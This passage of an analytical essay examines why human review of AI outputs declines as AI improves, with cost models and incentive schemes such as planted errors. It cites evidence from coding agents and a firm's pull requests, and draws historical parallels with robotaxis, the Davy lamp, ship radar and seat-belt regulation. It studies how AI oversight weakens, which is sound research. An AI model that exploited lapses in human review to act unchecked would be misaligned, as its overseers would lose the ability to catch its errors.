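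The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. No comparison group saw dangerous commands often, so the test can't separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the 13.6% detection rate is far below the 80% in the example. At 13.6%, an $8 review would pay for itself only if the AI made errors on more than 14.7% of tasks. Approving a command takes a few seconds and costs much less than $8, which may be why people still do it.

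If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, harm can rise even before the firm stops reviewing. Suppose the detection rate falls in proportion to the error rate, from 80% at an error rate of 5% to 64% at 4%. Expected harm then rises from $4 to $5.76. The firm stops reviewing when the error rate falls to about 3.5%, and harm jumps from about $6 to about $14.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

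A firm can see whether the final output is right, but usually not how carefully the reviewer checked it, so it might pay reviewers only for correct outputs. But the AI is nearly always right, so a reviewer who approves everything would nearly always get paid.

Suppose a careful review takes effort that the reviewer values at 40 cents, and raises the detection rate from zero to 80%. To make that effort worthwhile, the firm must pay the reviewer at least $10 per correct output at an error rate of 5%, $20 at 2.5% and $100 at 0.5%. The firm has to make this payment on almost every task.

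Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the *human–AI contracting paradox*. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by delaying its use of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao find a similar effect in their model, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so motivating the worker costs more.

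The example shows why a firm might prefer worse AI. If the payment for correct outputs replaces the flat $8 fee, harm and pay together cost the firm $13.90 per task at an error rate of 5% and $15.60 at 4%. The firm stops using review once the error rate falls to about 3.9%, and it is better off with the 5% system than with any whose error rate is between about 3.5% and 5%. Under the flat fee, a lower error rate always reduced the firm's costs.

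Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. More complicated rules that base pay only on whether outputs are correct can't keep this payment bounded either, but the proven minimum for them grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, that minimum rises by less than 80% when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, compared with tenfold under linear pay.

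Their solution is for the firm to plant wrong AI outputs in some tasks where it already knows the answer, and to pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they catch. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a $10 bonus, looking carefully earns a reviewer an average of 40 cents a task, however reliable the AI is. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected.

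A bounty for each real error would also work in this example. At an error rate of 0.5% the bounty would have to be $100, but the firm would pay it so rarely that the average cost would still be 40 cents a task. The proof doesn't rule out such a bounty, because it depends on what the AI proposed as well as on whether the final output is right. But the firm would have to verify every correction, and reviewers may dislike being paid in rare, large sums.

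Neither method lowers the cost of the reviewer's time. If that time costs $8 a task, review still costs more than it saves at an error rate of 2%, even when every reviewer is alert.

### Reviewing less instead of not at all

Firms can often shorten a review rather than drop it. In the earlier example where a firm chose its review time, it spent 6.9 minutes reviewing each task, which left $5 of harm when τ was 5. If better AI halves the errors, the firm cuts its reviews to 3.5 minutes and harm is still $5. Harm does not jump, but customers gain nothing from the better AI until the firm stops reviewing altogether.

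A similar thing happens if the firm reviews each task either fully or not at all, but the loss from an error differs between tasks. Suppose this loss is spread evenly between $0 and $800, with the same $400 average as before. At an error rate of 5%, the firm reviews only tasks where an error would cost more than $200, and average harm is $5. At 2.5%, the cut-off is $400 and average harm is $4. At 1.25%, the firm reviews nothing and average harm is back to $5, so customers are no safer than when the AI made four times as many errors.

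Firms can also send reviewers only the tasks where the AI is unsure. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that this was the best policy, and that people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

For example, suppose a warning signal flags 10% of tasks, and those tasks contain 70% of the errors. At an average error rate of 2%, 14% of the flagged tasks contain an error, so reviewing them easily pays. Averaged over all tasks, review costs 80 cents a task and reduces expected harm from $8 to $3.52. If the signal still flags 10% of tasks and 70% of errors as the AI improves, reviewing flagged tasks pays until the average error rate falls below about 0.36%.

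The same signal increases harm at an error rate of 5%. Without the signal, the firm reviews everything, and harm is $4. With it, the firm knows that only 1.7% of the unflagged tasks contain an error, so it stops reviewing them, and harm rises to $8.80. Selective review therefore improves safety if the firm would otherwise review nothing, but can reduce it if the firm would otherwise review everything.

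Automated checks raise a similar problem. In a test by Anthropic, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If a nearly free check caught 89% of errors in the $400 example, it would cut a 5% error rate to 0.55%. The firm would drop human review, and harm would fall from $4 to $2.20. But a check that caught only 60% would cut the error rate to 2%, and the firm would again drop human review. Harm would then rise to $8, double the $4 before the firm had the check.

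Cheaper human review is safer in this respect, because it lowers the error rate at which the firm stops reviewing. If a tool cuts the cost of a review from $8 to $4 without reducing the detection rate, the firm keeps reviewing until the error rate falls to 1.25%. Harm then jumps from $1 to $5, half the previous increase.

### Higher stakes and rare disasters

A firm may respond to better AI by giving it more important work. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2% but the loss from an error rises from $400 to $1,000, review is worth its cost again, and expected harm with review is $4, the same as at the start. In this example, a firm that bears the whole loss and knows its error rates reviews any task whose expected harm without review is more than $10, because an $8 review would pay for itself.

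But the firm may not know the error rate on the new work. Suppose it measures an error rate of 2% on database changes, then moves its agents to contracts, where an error costs $450. Using the 2% rate, it calculates that a review would prevent $7.20 of harm, and skips the review. If the true error rate on contracts is 10%, expected harm is $45 a task.

The firm might not find out for years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents work unusually well in software because programs can verify their output and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half the actions agents took through its public interface for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. Much of what firms learn about agents'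 reliability therefore comes from a field where errors are comparatively easy to find.

A firm's recorded average loss can also be too low if disasters are rare. Suppose 9,999 errors in 10,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $3 million, so the average is $400. A firm that does 2,000 tasks a day at an error rate of 5% makes 100 errors a day and has a disaster about once in 100 days. There is a 74% chance that it has none in its first 30 days. Its recorded losses would then average $100 an error, or $5 a task, and an $8 review would not seem worthwhile. If the firm stops reviewing, expected harm is $20 a task instead of $4.

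Better AI can make the average loss per error more misleading. Suppose an upgrade removes most of the $100 errors, so the total error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but disasters remain as common as before. If the firm still assumes an average loss of $400 per error, it stops reviewing. Expected harm per task is then $17, $15 of it from disasters.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through the public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the almost one million actions in its sample. The company warns that reassuring averages like this can obscure the riskiest uses.

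### Evidence from coding agents

The same study, published in February 2026, found that Claude Code users let the agent work more freely as they gained experience. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

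Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions fits the prediction that people check less as AI improves, but it could also mean that people checked just as much and found fewer mistakes to correct.

People don't necessarily check more when the work is harder. On Anthropic's public interface, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step is less practical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. The figures rely on Claude's own classifications, and the company can't see reviews its customers carry out later.

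Users seem to save their effort for decisions where it matters more. In the August 2026 figures, they approve 97% of requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review individual actions for high-stakes changes to systems that customers use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about a single firm. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting, at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the firm's pull requests.

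| | Early in the period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The firm produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed more changes than before, but a smaller share of the total. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Each reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment, but commented on no more than before.

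The threshold rule allows two explanations for this. The firm may have thought AI-written code was reliable enough to need less review, or reviewers' time may have become more valuable because there was much more to check. The data fit the second explanation better. Pull requests the firm labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments.

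He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as people had, or the human reviews may have caught little. These measures miss defects that nobody has noticed, so He and colleagues don't rule out a loss of quality.

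Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects used in AI research. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate for people who ran fleets of agents fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

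In another sample of open-source work, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review. Among contributors using AI, those who didn't own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the opposite of the pattern for work without AI.

People may take longer to review code when AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At their firm, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

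### Taking safety drivers out of robotaxis

A safety driver reviews a self-driving taxi's driving and costs about the same per mile however rarely the car makes a mistake. Suppose the driver costs $2 a mile and prevents 80% of crashes. If the car would crash once in 11,000 miles without the driver, the driver prevents one crash every 13,750 miles and is worth paying if the average crash costs more than $27,500. If the car would crash once in 200,000 miles, the driver is worth paying only if the average crash costs more than $500,000.

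Waymo opened rides without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. By early September 2026, it was also offering rides there in the Cybercab, which it presents as fully autonomous. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe* relays reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had opened an investigation of the vehicle by then.

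The monitored cars crashed nine times in roughly 500,000 miles from July to November 2025, or about once every 55,000 miles, according to Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, after an adjustment for crashes that never reach the police. Because nine crashes is a small sample, the true rate for the monitored cars could plausibly be anywhere from one in 30,000 miles to one in 120,000. The comparison also depends on how many minor bumps the adjustment for human drivers includes.

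The crash rate of cars with monitors aboard doesn't include the crashes that the monitors prevented. If the monitors prevented 80% of crashes, the same cars would crash about five times as often without them. To decide when to remove the monitors, a company needs to know how often they stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

People can also cause crashes when they take over. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in at least two crashes, a remote operator was driving while a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. One operator drove over a curb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour.

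Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. That is more crashes per month than the monitored cars had, but we can't tell whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calculates from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than the miles driven. Motorhead is a critic of the company, and a change in where the cars drive could also raise the crash rate.

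In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 of its driverless cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, CBS News reports. A safety driver could have braked for a gate, but only in one car at a time. Repairing the software could fix the fault across the whole fleet.

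## Safety inventions in mining and shipping

AI agents and robotaxis have only a few years of accident records, while coal mines and ships have centuries of them. Two inventions, the Davy lamp and marine radar, are standard examples of risk compensation. In the usual account, mine owners responded to the lamp by sending miners into more dangerous coal seams, and captains responded to radar by keeping up their speed in fog. There is good evidence that some owners and captains did this, but much weaker evidence that the inventions failed to make people safer.

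### How the Davy lamp works

Coal gives off methane, which miners called *firedamp*. When enough of it mixes with air, a candle flame can set off an explosion. An explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys in May 1812. A society formed at Sunderland the next year to prevent such accidents, and it later asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how Davy developed his safety lamp in the last three months of 1815. George Stephenson, a colliery engineer, developed another at the same time, almost certainly independently.

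Davy put the flame inside a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Air and firedamp can enter through the holes, and the firedamp may burn inside the lamp, but the metal absorbs so much heat that the gas outside stays too cool to ignite.

The gauze in a safety lamp protects miners only while the air is still and the wire is cool, as The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* explained in 1843. A strong draught can drive the flame through the holes, and red-hot wire can ignite some gases without any flame.

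### Opening the gassy seams

Before 1815, the main alternative to a naked flame was the steel mill, a wheel that threw off sparks as someone turned it against a flint. It gave a weak light, needed two people to take turns at the wheel, and could still cause an explosion. John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north-east, told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that the Davy lamp cost five or six shillings and had completely replaced the steel mill (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*).

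Buddle said that many collieries then at work could not have existed without the lamp, and that others had reopened and were producing the best coal. *Coal Mines Inspection*, Boyd's Victorian history, adds that the lamp let miners take out the coal pillars they had previously left standing. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, a set of instructions for colliers that a Royal Commission reprinted in 1842, describes firedamp as an almost insurmountable obstacle to working many pits before the lamp.

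These seams resemble the technology in Trammell's model that is too dangerous to use until safety improves. A lamp that makes every seam safer can therefore still increase the number of deaths, and even the number of deaths per miner.

Suppose four of the 1,000 miners in an ordinary pit die each year, and the lamp cuts this to two. A gassy pit nearby would kill 20 in every 1,000 each year without the lamp, so it stays shut. With the lamp it would kill six in every 1,000, and the owner opens it. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the result depends on the size of the new pit.

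| Miners in the gassy pit | Deaths a year, both pits | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the lamp) | 4 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 4.7 |

### Deaths before and after the lamp

Buddle told the Lords that deaths had stayed "nearly about the same" over 34 years, and miners had used the lamp for slightly less than half that time. He thought the lamp had made explosions less likely in any given mine, but that owners were now working more dangerous mines. Boyd reports him as saying that deaths had risen, which the transcript doesn't support. Buddle knew the mines better than almost anyone, though as a manager he had a reason to blame the seams rather than management.

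In 1835, the House of Commons Select Committee on Accidents in Mines counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the safety lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20%. It attributed the increase to higher output, larger workings, and the opening of new seams with more gas.

A third count, which John Sykes estimated from newspaper reports, shows a much larger rise in deaths in north-east England. Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)* reproduces his totals for successive 15-year periods from 1770, which were 47, 170, 323 and 587. Deaths rose by 82% from the third period to the fourth, when the lamp came in. But they had risen by 90% from the second to the third, so their percentage growth was no faster after the lamp was introduced.

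None of these counts is reliable. The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate numbers, and many counties sent it no returns. Its totals are also hard to reconcile. It estimated 954 deaths in the 25 years before 1835. If 538 of them came after the lamp, about 416 came in the seven years or so before it. That leaves only about 31 of the 447 pre-lamp deaths for the preceding 11 years. Yet two explosions in 1805 alone killed 73 people, so the totals must cover different sets of mines.

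Sykes also missed deaths. The Pitt Rivers Museum quotes a figure of 558 deaths in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815 from major incidents alone, while Sykes found only 493 deaths of all kinds in almost the same 30 years.

Record-keeping also improved at about the time the lamp was introduced. Before 1813, coroners did not usually hold inquests on people killed in collieries. The Sunderland society complained about this to magistrates, and inquests then became common. Some of the apparent rise in deaths may therefore be a rise in the share recorded. A single explosion could also change the comparison. While the Select Committee was sitting, one at Wallsend killed 102 people, almost a fifth as many as the committee had counted for the whole period since the lamp arrived.

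### Deaths per ton and per miner

If deaths rose by 20%, deaths per ton almost certainly still fell, because output was growing so quickly. Boyd puts British output at 10 million tons in 1800 and 15 million in 1816. By 1850 it had reached 62.5 million, according to Lancaster University's *The Industrial Revolution, coal mining, and the Felling Colliery Disaster*.

James reports the same for the north-east, where deaths per million tons rose steeply up to 1815 and then fell just as steeply. The lamp may not explain all of the fall, because Felling and other very large explosions happened in the years just before its introduction, so some improvement was likely anyway.

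A fall in deaths per ton doesn't mean a miner's job became safer, because each miner may have been producing more coal. Buddle estimated that 21,000 people worked at the collieries on the Tyne and Wear. If all 538 deaths since the lamp was introduced had been among them, about 1.4 workers in every 1,000 would have died each year. But *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives a British rate of 1.61 per 1,000 for 1890–94, after decades of improvement. Mining can hardly have been safer in the 1820s, so the committee probably missed a large share of the deaths. To work out how the risk to each miner changed, we would also need the number of people who worked in the mines before 1815, which Buddle didn't give.

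So owners used the lamp to open more dangerous mines, but nobody has shown that it caused more deaths than it prevented. The numbers fall well short of supporting the phrase "a fatal gift", which Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry* quotes from one writer. Britain's demand for coal was growing fast, and without the lamp, owners might have met some of it by sending more people with candles into existing mines.

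### Ventilation and faulty lamps

Some of the deaths after 1815 had more to do with poor ventilation than with new seams. After an explosion at the St. Hilda pit, a committee of South Shields residents spent three years investigating mine accidents. It concluded that mine operators had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while neglecting ventilation, which it considered far more important. To save the cost of extra shafts, one colliery ventilated at least 70 miles of passages through a single shaft less than 14 feet across.

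This looks like crowding out, since the owners accepted one safeguard and economised on another. It didn't happen everywhere, though. In 1813 Buddle thought about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute was enough for a gassy mine, but by 1829 he wanted 18,000 in one of his collieries.

But better ventilation could make the lamp more dangerous, because a strong enough current could push the flame through the gauze. Buddle's earlier standard was a current of three feet a second through an airway of 30 to 40 square feet. Carrying 18,000 cubic feet a minute through the same airway would require a current of 7.5 to 10 feet a second. Davy knew about the danger and suggested shielding the lamp, but some people who had spent years around mines had never heard of it.

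The 1835 Select Committee tested every lamp it could find, and gas exploded inside all of them except one, made by Upton and Roberts. Five years later, the South Shields committee found no northern mine that used it. The lamp went out if a miner dropped his hand suddenly, and it soon became smoky. The South Shields committee feared that miners would take dangerous measures to keep it alight, which would make it worse than an ordinary gauze lamp.

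The Davy lamp was also dim. In 1866 The Engineer's *Lighting the way for mine safety* reported that about 1,000 miners died in British collieries each year, and its journalists felt "little doubt" that bad light was indirectly responsible for many of the deaths. In poor light, a miner may not notice that the roof is about to fall. Buddle had written in 1813 that ordinary accidents caused more harm than explosions, so even a lamp that prevented every explosion would have left most of the danger.

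### What made mines safer later

Deaths per miner fell by 50% to 75% in Britain, France, Belgium and Austria between 1850 and 1900, according to Murray and Silvestre in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*. They credit many small inventions, including lamps that stayed lit in moving air, mechanical fans, safer explosives, stronger ropes, and catches that held a lift cage if its rope broke. Belgium made one of the new lamps compulsory in 1851. By 1876, British mines had about 200 of the most popular type of fan.

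Using data from France and Prussia, Murray and Silvestre find fewer deaths from firedamp explosions in countries and years with more mine fans. They do not compare individual mines. They find less consistent evidence that government inspection reduced deaths, although other historians have given it more of the credit. In Britain, death rates had more than halved before effective inspection began in 1872, but in Prussia, a stricter mining law was followed by fewer deaths from collapsing roofs and walls.

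How much safer French coal mining became depends on whether we count total deaths, deaths per miner or deaths per ton. In 1885, accidents killed 169 of France's nearly 100,000 coal miners. At the turn of the century the number of deaths was about the same, but there were two-thirds more miners, so the risk to each had fallen by about 40%. Output had nearly doubled by 1903, so deaths per ton had fallen by almost half.

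Owners were still using better technology to reach more difficult coal. The deepest French mine was 630 metres deep in 1873 and over 800 in 1895. But the risk to each miner fell, so any extra risk from working at such depths offset only part of the gain in safety.

### Radar and speed in fog

A ship's radar uses the echoes of radio pulses to find the distance and direction of other ships. Suppose two ships approach head-on at a combined speed of 40 knots, in fog that limits visibility to half a nautical mile. Without radar, the crews have 45 seconds to react once they see each other. With radar that detects a ship 12 nautical miles away, they have 18 minutes. Slowing down then seems much less urgent, and a captain with a timetable has a good reason to maintain speed.

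Early radar screens showed where another ship was, but not where it was heading. Officers had to plot several positions to work out its course, and it could change course while they did so. When ships were nearly head-on, a small error in bearing could make the other ship appear to be on the wrong side. At 10 miles, a two-degree error moves its apparent position by about a third of a mile.

The best-known example is the collision between the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* and the Swedish liner *Stockholm* off Nantucket on 25 July 1956. Each ship had detected the other on radar. The *Andrea Doria* had slowed only slightly for the fog, to about 22 knots, and the *Stockholm* was doing about 18. The *Andrea Doria*'s officers expected to pass starboard to starboard, while the *Stockholm*'s expected to pass port to port. As the ships drew near, the *Andrea Doria* turned left and the *Stockholm* turned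 right, and they collided. Fifty-one people died, and the *Andrea Doria* sank the next morning.

WorkBoat's *Learning from experience, part III* calls this "a classic radar-assisted collision" and blames the officers on both ships for not taking adequate action. Radar may well have made them too confident. But liners collided in fog before radar existed, as the *Republic* and the *Florida* did in 1909, also off Nantucket. We can't tell from one collision how fast the two captains would have gone without radar, or how many other collisions radar prevented.

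*Human Factors and the Collision Problem* (1969) estimates that collisions per day of fog rose about thirtyfold in the 15 years after radar came into use. The article takes this as proof that many mariners were relying on radar to avoid collisions instead of slowing down.

Counting collisions per foggy day allows for changes in the weather but not in traffic. If every ship can meet every other, doubling the number of ships roughly quadruples the number of encounters, so traffic would have to grow about 5.5-fold to explain a thirtyfold rise by itself. That is implausible in 15 years. But if few collisions were recorded at the start, a modest number of extra ones, or better reporting, could produce a huge ratio. I would treat the figure as a sign that something went wrong, but not as a measure of how much radar increased the danger.

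The English Channel area had a smaller rise, from 60 collisions in the eight years to May 1963 to 94 in the next eight. Traffic could more easily explain this rise, since by the same rule a 25% increase in traffic would be enough. Ships had also begun to use radar before both periods. A better test would compare the speeds of ships with and without radar in the same fog, and then count collisions per encounter.

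If radar did raise the risk of collision, either captains overrated it, like the misinformed developer in the earlier example, or the time they saved was worth the extra danger.

### Perrow's "normal accidents"

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some systems, such as nuclear plants, the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. Small failures in these systems occasionally combine into a disaster, however careful the operators are. Adding a safety device may not help, because it makes the system more complicated and often lets the people in charge run it faster or in worse weather.

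Shipping was one of his main cases. He described it as a system that encourages errors, because owners press captains to keep to schedule, junior officers hesitate to question the captain, and international regulation is weak. He was especially interested in collisions between ships that would have passed safely if one had not made a late turn. Such turns can seem sensible to officers who have misread the other ship's course.

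Critics have mostly attacked Perrow's general theory. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that organisations can run complex, fast-moving systems for years with very few serious accidents. Andrew Hopkins objected that the theory's central terms are too vague to measure and that it applies to only a few accidents.

Neither criticism settles whether radar led ships to go faster. A captain under pressure to arrive on time might speed up in a simple system too, so this part of Perrow's argument could be right even if his theory of complex systems is wrong. But this part still needs evidence about ships' speeds, which examples of collisions can't provide.

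### When ships became safer

In the 1780s, roughly 5% of British ships that left for the United States in summer never returned, according to *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar, 2019). At that rate, a captain who made ten such voyages had a 60% chance of never losing a ship. Halving the risk would raise that chance to 78%.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Kelly and colleagues find that losses and insurance rates on ocean routes both fell by almost half between the 1780s and the 1820s. The agreement between the two measures strengthens the evidence that the risk itself fell. Insurance rates could also fall because of greater competition among underwriters, and recorded losses could fall because of gaps in the records, but neither problem would affect both measures.

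Kelly and Ó Gráda (2017), in *Technological Dynamism in a Stagnant Sector*, find that between 1760 and 1825 the risk of an Atlantic ship being wrecked fell by a third, and the risk of it foundering (filling with water and sinking) fell by two thirds. Shipbuilders had replaced stepped decks with stronger, continuous ones based on Indian designs, and were reinforcing hulls with iron. Sailors had much better charts and affordable navigation manuals. The chronometer, a precise clock for finding longitude, made little difference because it was still too expensive and unreliable for most ships.

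These loss rates already include the effects of how captains responded to the inventions. Some may have carried more sail in high winds or gone closer to the coast because they trusted their ships and charts. If so, the inventions would have reduced the risk by more than half had captains stayed as cautious as before. We can't tell how much of the reduction their extra risk-taking offset, but it clearly didn't offset all of it.

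If voyages more than doubled, the total number of wrecks could still have risen, as crashes did in Trammell's example of early aircraft.

One of the inventions, covering hulls with copper sheets, also made ships faster. The copper kept out wood-eating shipworms and stopped weeds from growing on the hull and slowing the ship. Even an owner who cared only about speed had a reason to buy it, so some of the safety improvement came without any loss of performance.

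### Who chose the risk and who bore it

Miners died in seams that the mine owners had decided to open. In 1844, an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 men and boys. Michael Faraday, who inspected the mine for the government, found himself sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked candle. The jury called the explosion an accident, and James explains that this verdict meant the owners did not have to compensate the families.

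Sinking a pit could cost more than £30,000, and Buddle said that nobody would insure one. A large explosion could therefore ruin an owner's investment, but one that killed a few miners and left the workings intact might cost him very little. Owners were also far from any performance boundary, because there was plenty of coal they couldn't yet reach and the market for coal was growing fast. Both conditions favoured using the lamp to mine more.

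By 1900, American mine owners had access to much the same inventions as British owners, but their mines were far more dangerous. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports 3.53 deaths per 1,000 workers in American bituminous coal mines in 1900–04, compared with 1.28 in British mines. American methods produced more coal per worker. Most American miners were also paid by the ton, so they lost wages whenever they stopped to make their workplace safer. Differences in geology may explain some of the gap, but the two countries had probably also chosen different points on a similar frontier.

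A liner's captain set its speed under pressure from the company's timetable. Because he would be aboard if the ship sank, he should have been more careful than a mine owner, unless radar had convinced him that there was little danger. The *Andrea Doria* was already close to its top speed in the fog, so better radar could hardly have made it go faster, and most of the benefit of any further improvement would have gone to safety.

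The owner of a sailing ship bore the loss if it sank, or paid to insure against it. If underwriters charged less for a stronger ship, the owner profited from its safety even in years without an accident. The law could also make the owner bear more of the loss, as it later did for tugs without radios in the American case of the *T.J. Hooper*. The crew still risked drowning, but a wreck that killed sailors usually destroyed the owner's property too, which fatal mine accidents did less often. The wind also limited how much of the safety gain a captain could trade for speed, because a stronger hull let him carry more sail in a gale but made the ship no faster in light winds.

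## Safety inventions in driving

Road safety researchers have much better data than exist for shipping, where nobody recorded how fast ships with and without radar sailed through the same fog. The US government has counted fatal crashes since 1975, carmakers add new devices to some models before others, and researchers in Munich once assigned taxi drivers to safer cars at random. Researchers can use these data to estimate the *offset*, the share of an expected safety gain that drivers cancel by taking more risk. The estimates range from almost none of the gain to all of it.

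### Peltzman's driver

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers install seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20% higher without these devices. In 1975 Sam Peltzman objected that the studies had left out how drivers would respond to the devices.

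In Peltzman's model, a driver benefits from driving more intensely, for example by arriving sooner, but is more likely to have an accident. A device that makes accidents less harmful gives the driver less reason to avoid them, so the driver takes more risk. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, who wrote about it in 1970.

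A simplified version shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a driver chooses the speed v that minimises

T/v + h·v²,

where T is how much the driver dislikes time on the road and h is how much an accident would hurt the driver. The chance of an accident rises with the square of speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives v³ = T/(2h). If new devices halve h, the driver goes 26% faster and has 59% more accidents. The driver's own risk falls by 21% instead of 50%, so the offset is partial.

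Pedestrians get no protection from a padded dashboard, and their risk rises by 59%. If 80 of every 100 people killed were in cars and 20 were pedestrians, total deaths would fall from 100 to about 95. An engineer who assumed that drivers wouldn't respond would have predicted a fall to 60.

Peltzman reported a similar pattern in American data. He estimated how death rates between 1947 and 1965 had varied with income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors. He used these relationships to project how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. Total deaths were about the same as projected. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

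Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete. He was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", a result quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He was more cautious about drivers' behaviour, and the abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) calls the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

### Problems with the projection

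Peltzman's result depends on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and road deaths are hard to project. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that the US death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010 and then stopped falling. Someone who extended the old trend would have expected the rate to drop by a third between 2010 and 2023. When it didn't, they might have concluded that every safety device introduced in those years was useless, or that drivers had offset all the benefits.

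National totals also mix the cars that had to meet the new standards with older cars, trucks and motorcycles. Deaths outside cars could rise just because more people were riding motorcycles. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's reliance on published trends with crash studies, which had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

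Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, compared individual vehicles, using data on 236,000 involved in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for the type and age of the vehicle, he estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Owners of newer cars may have been more careful drivers, which would make this estimate too high. But Robertson also found that cars built to the standards killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists per mile, whereas they should have killed more if drivers had responded to the standards by taking more risks.

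In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) also re-examined the evidence behind the claim that safer cars had failed to save lives.

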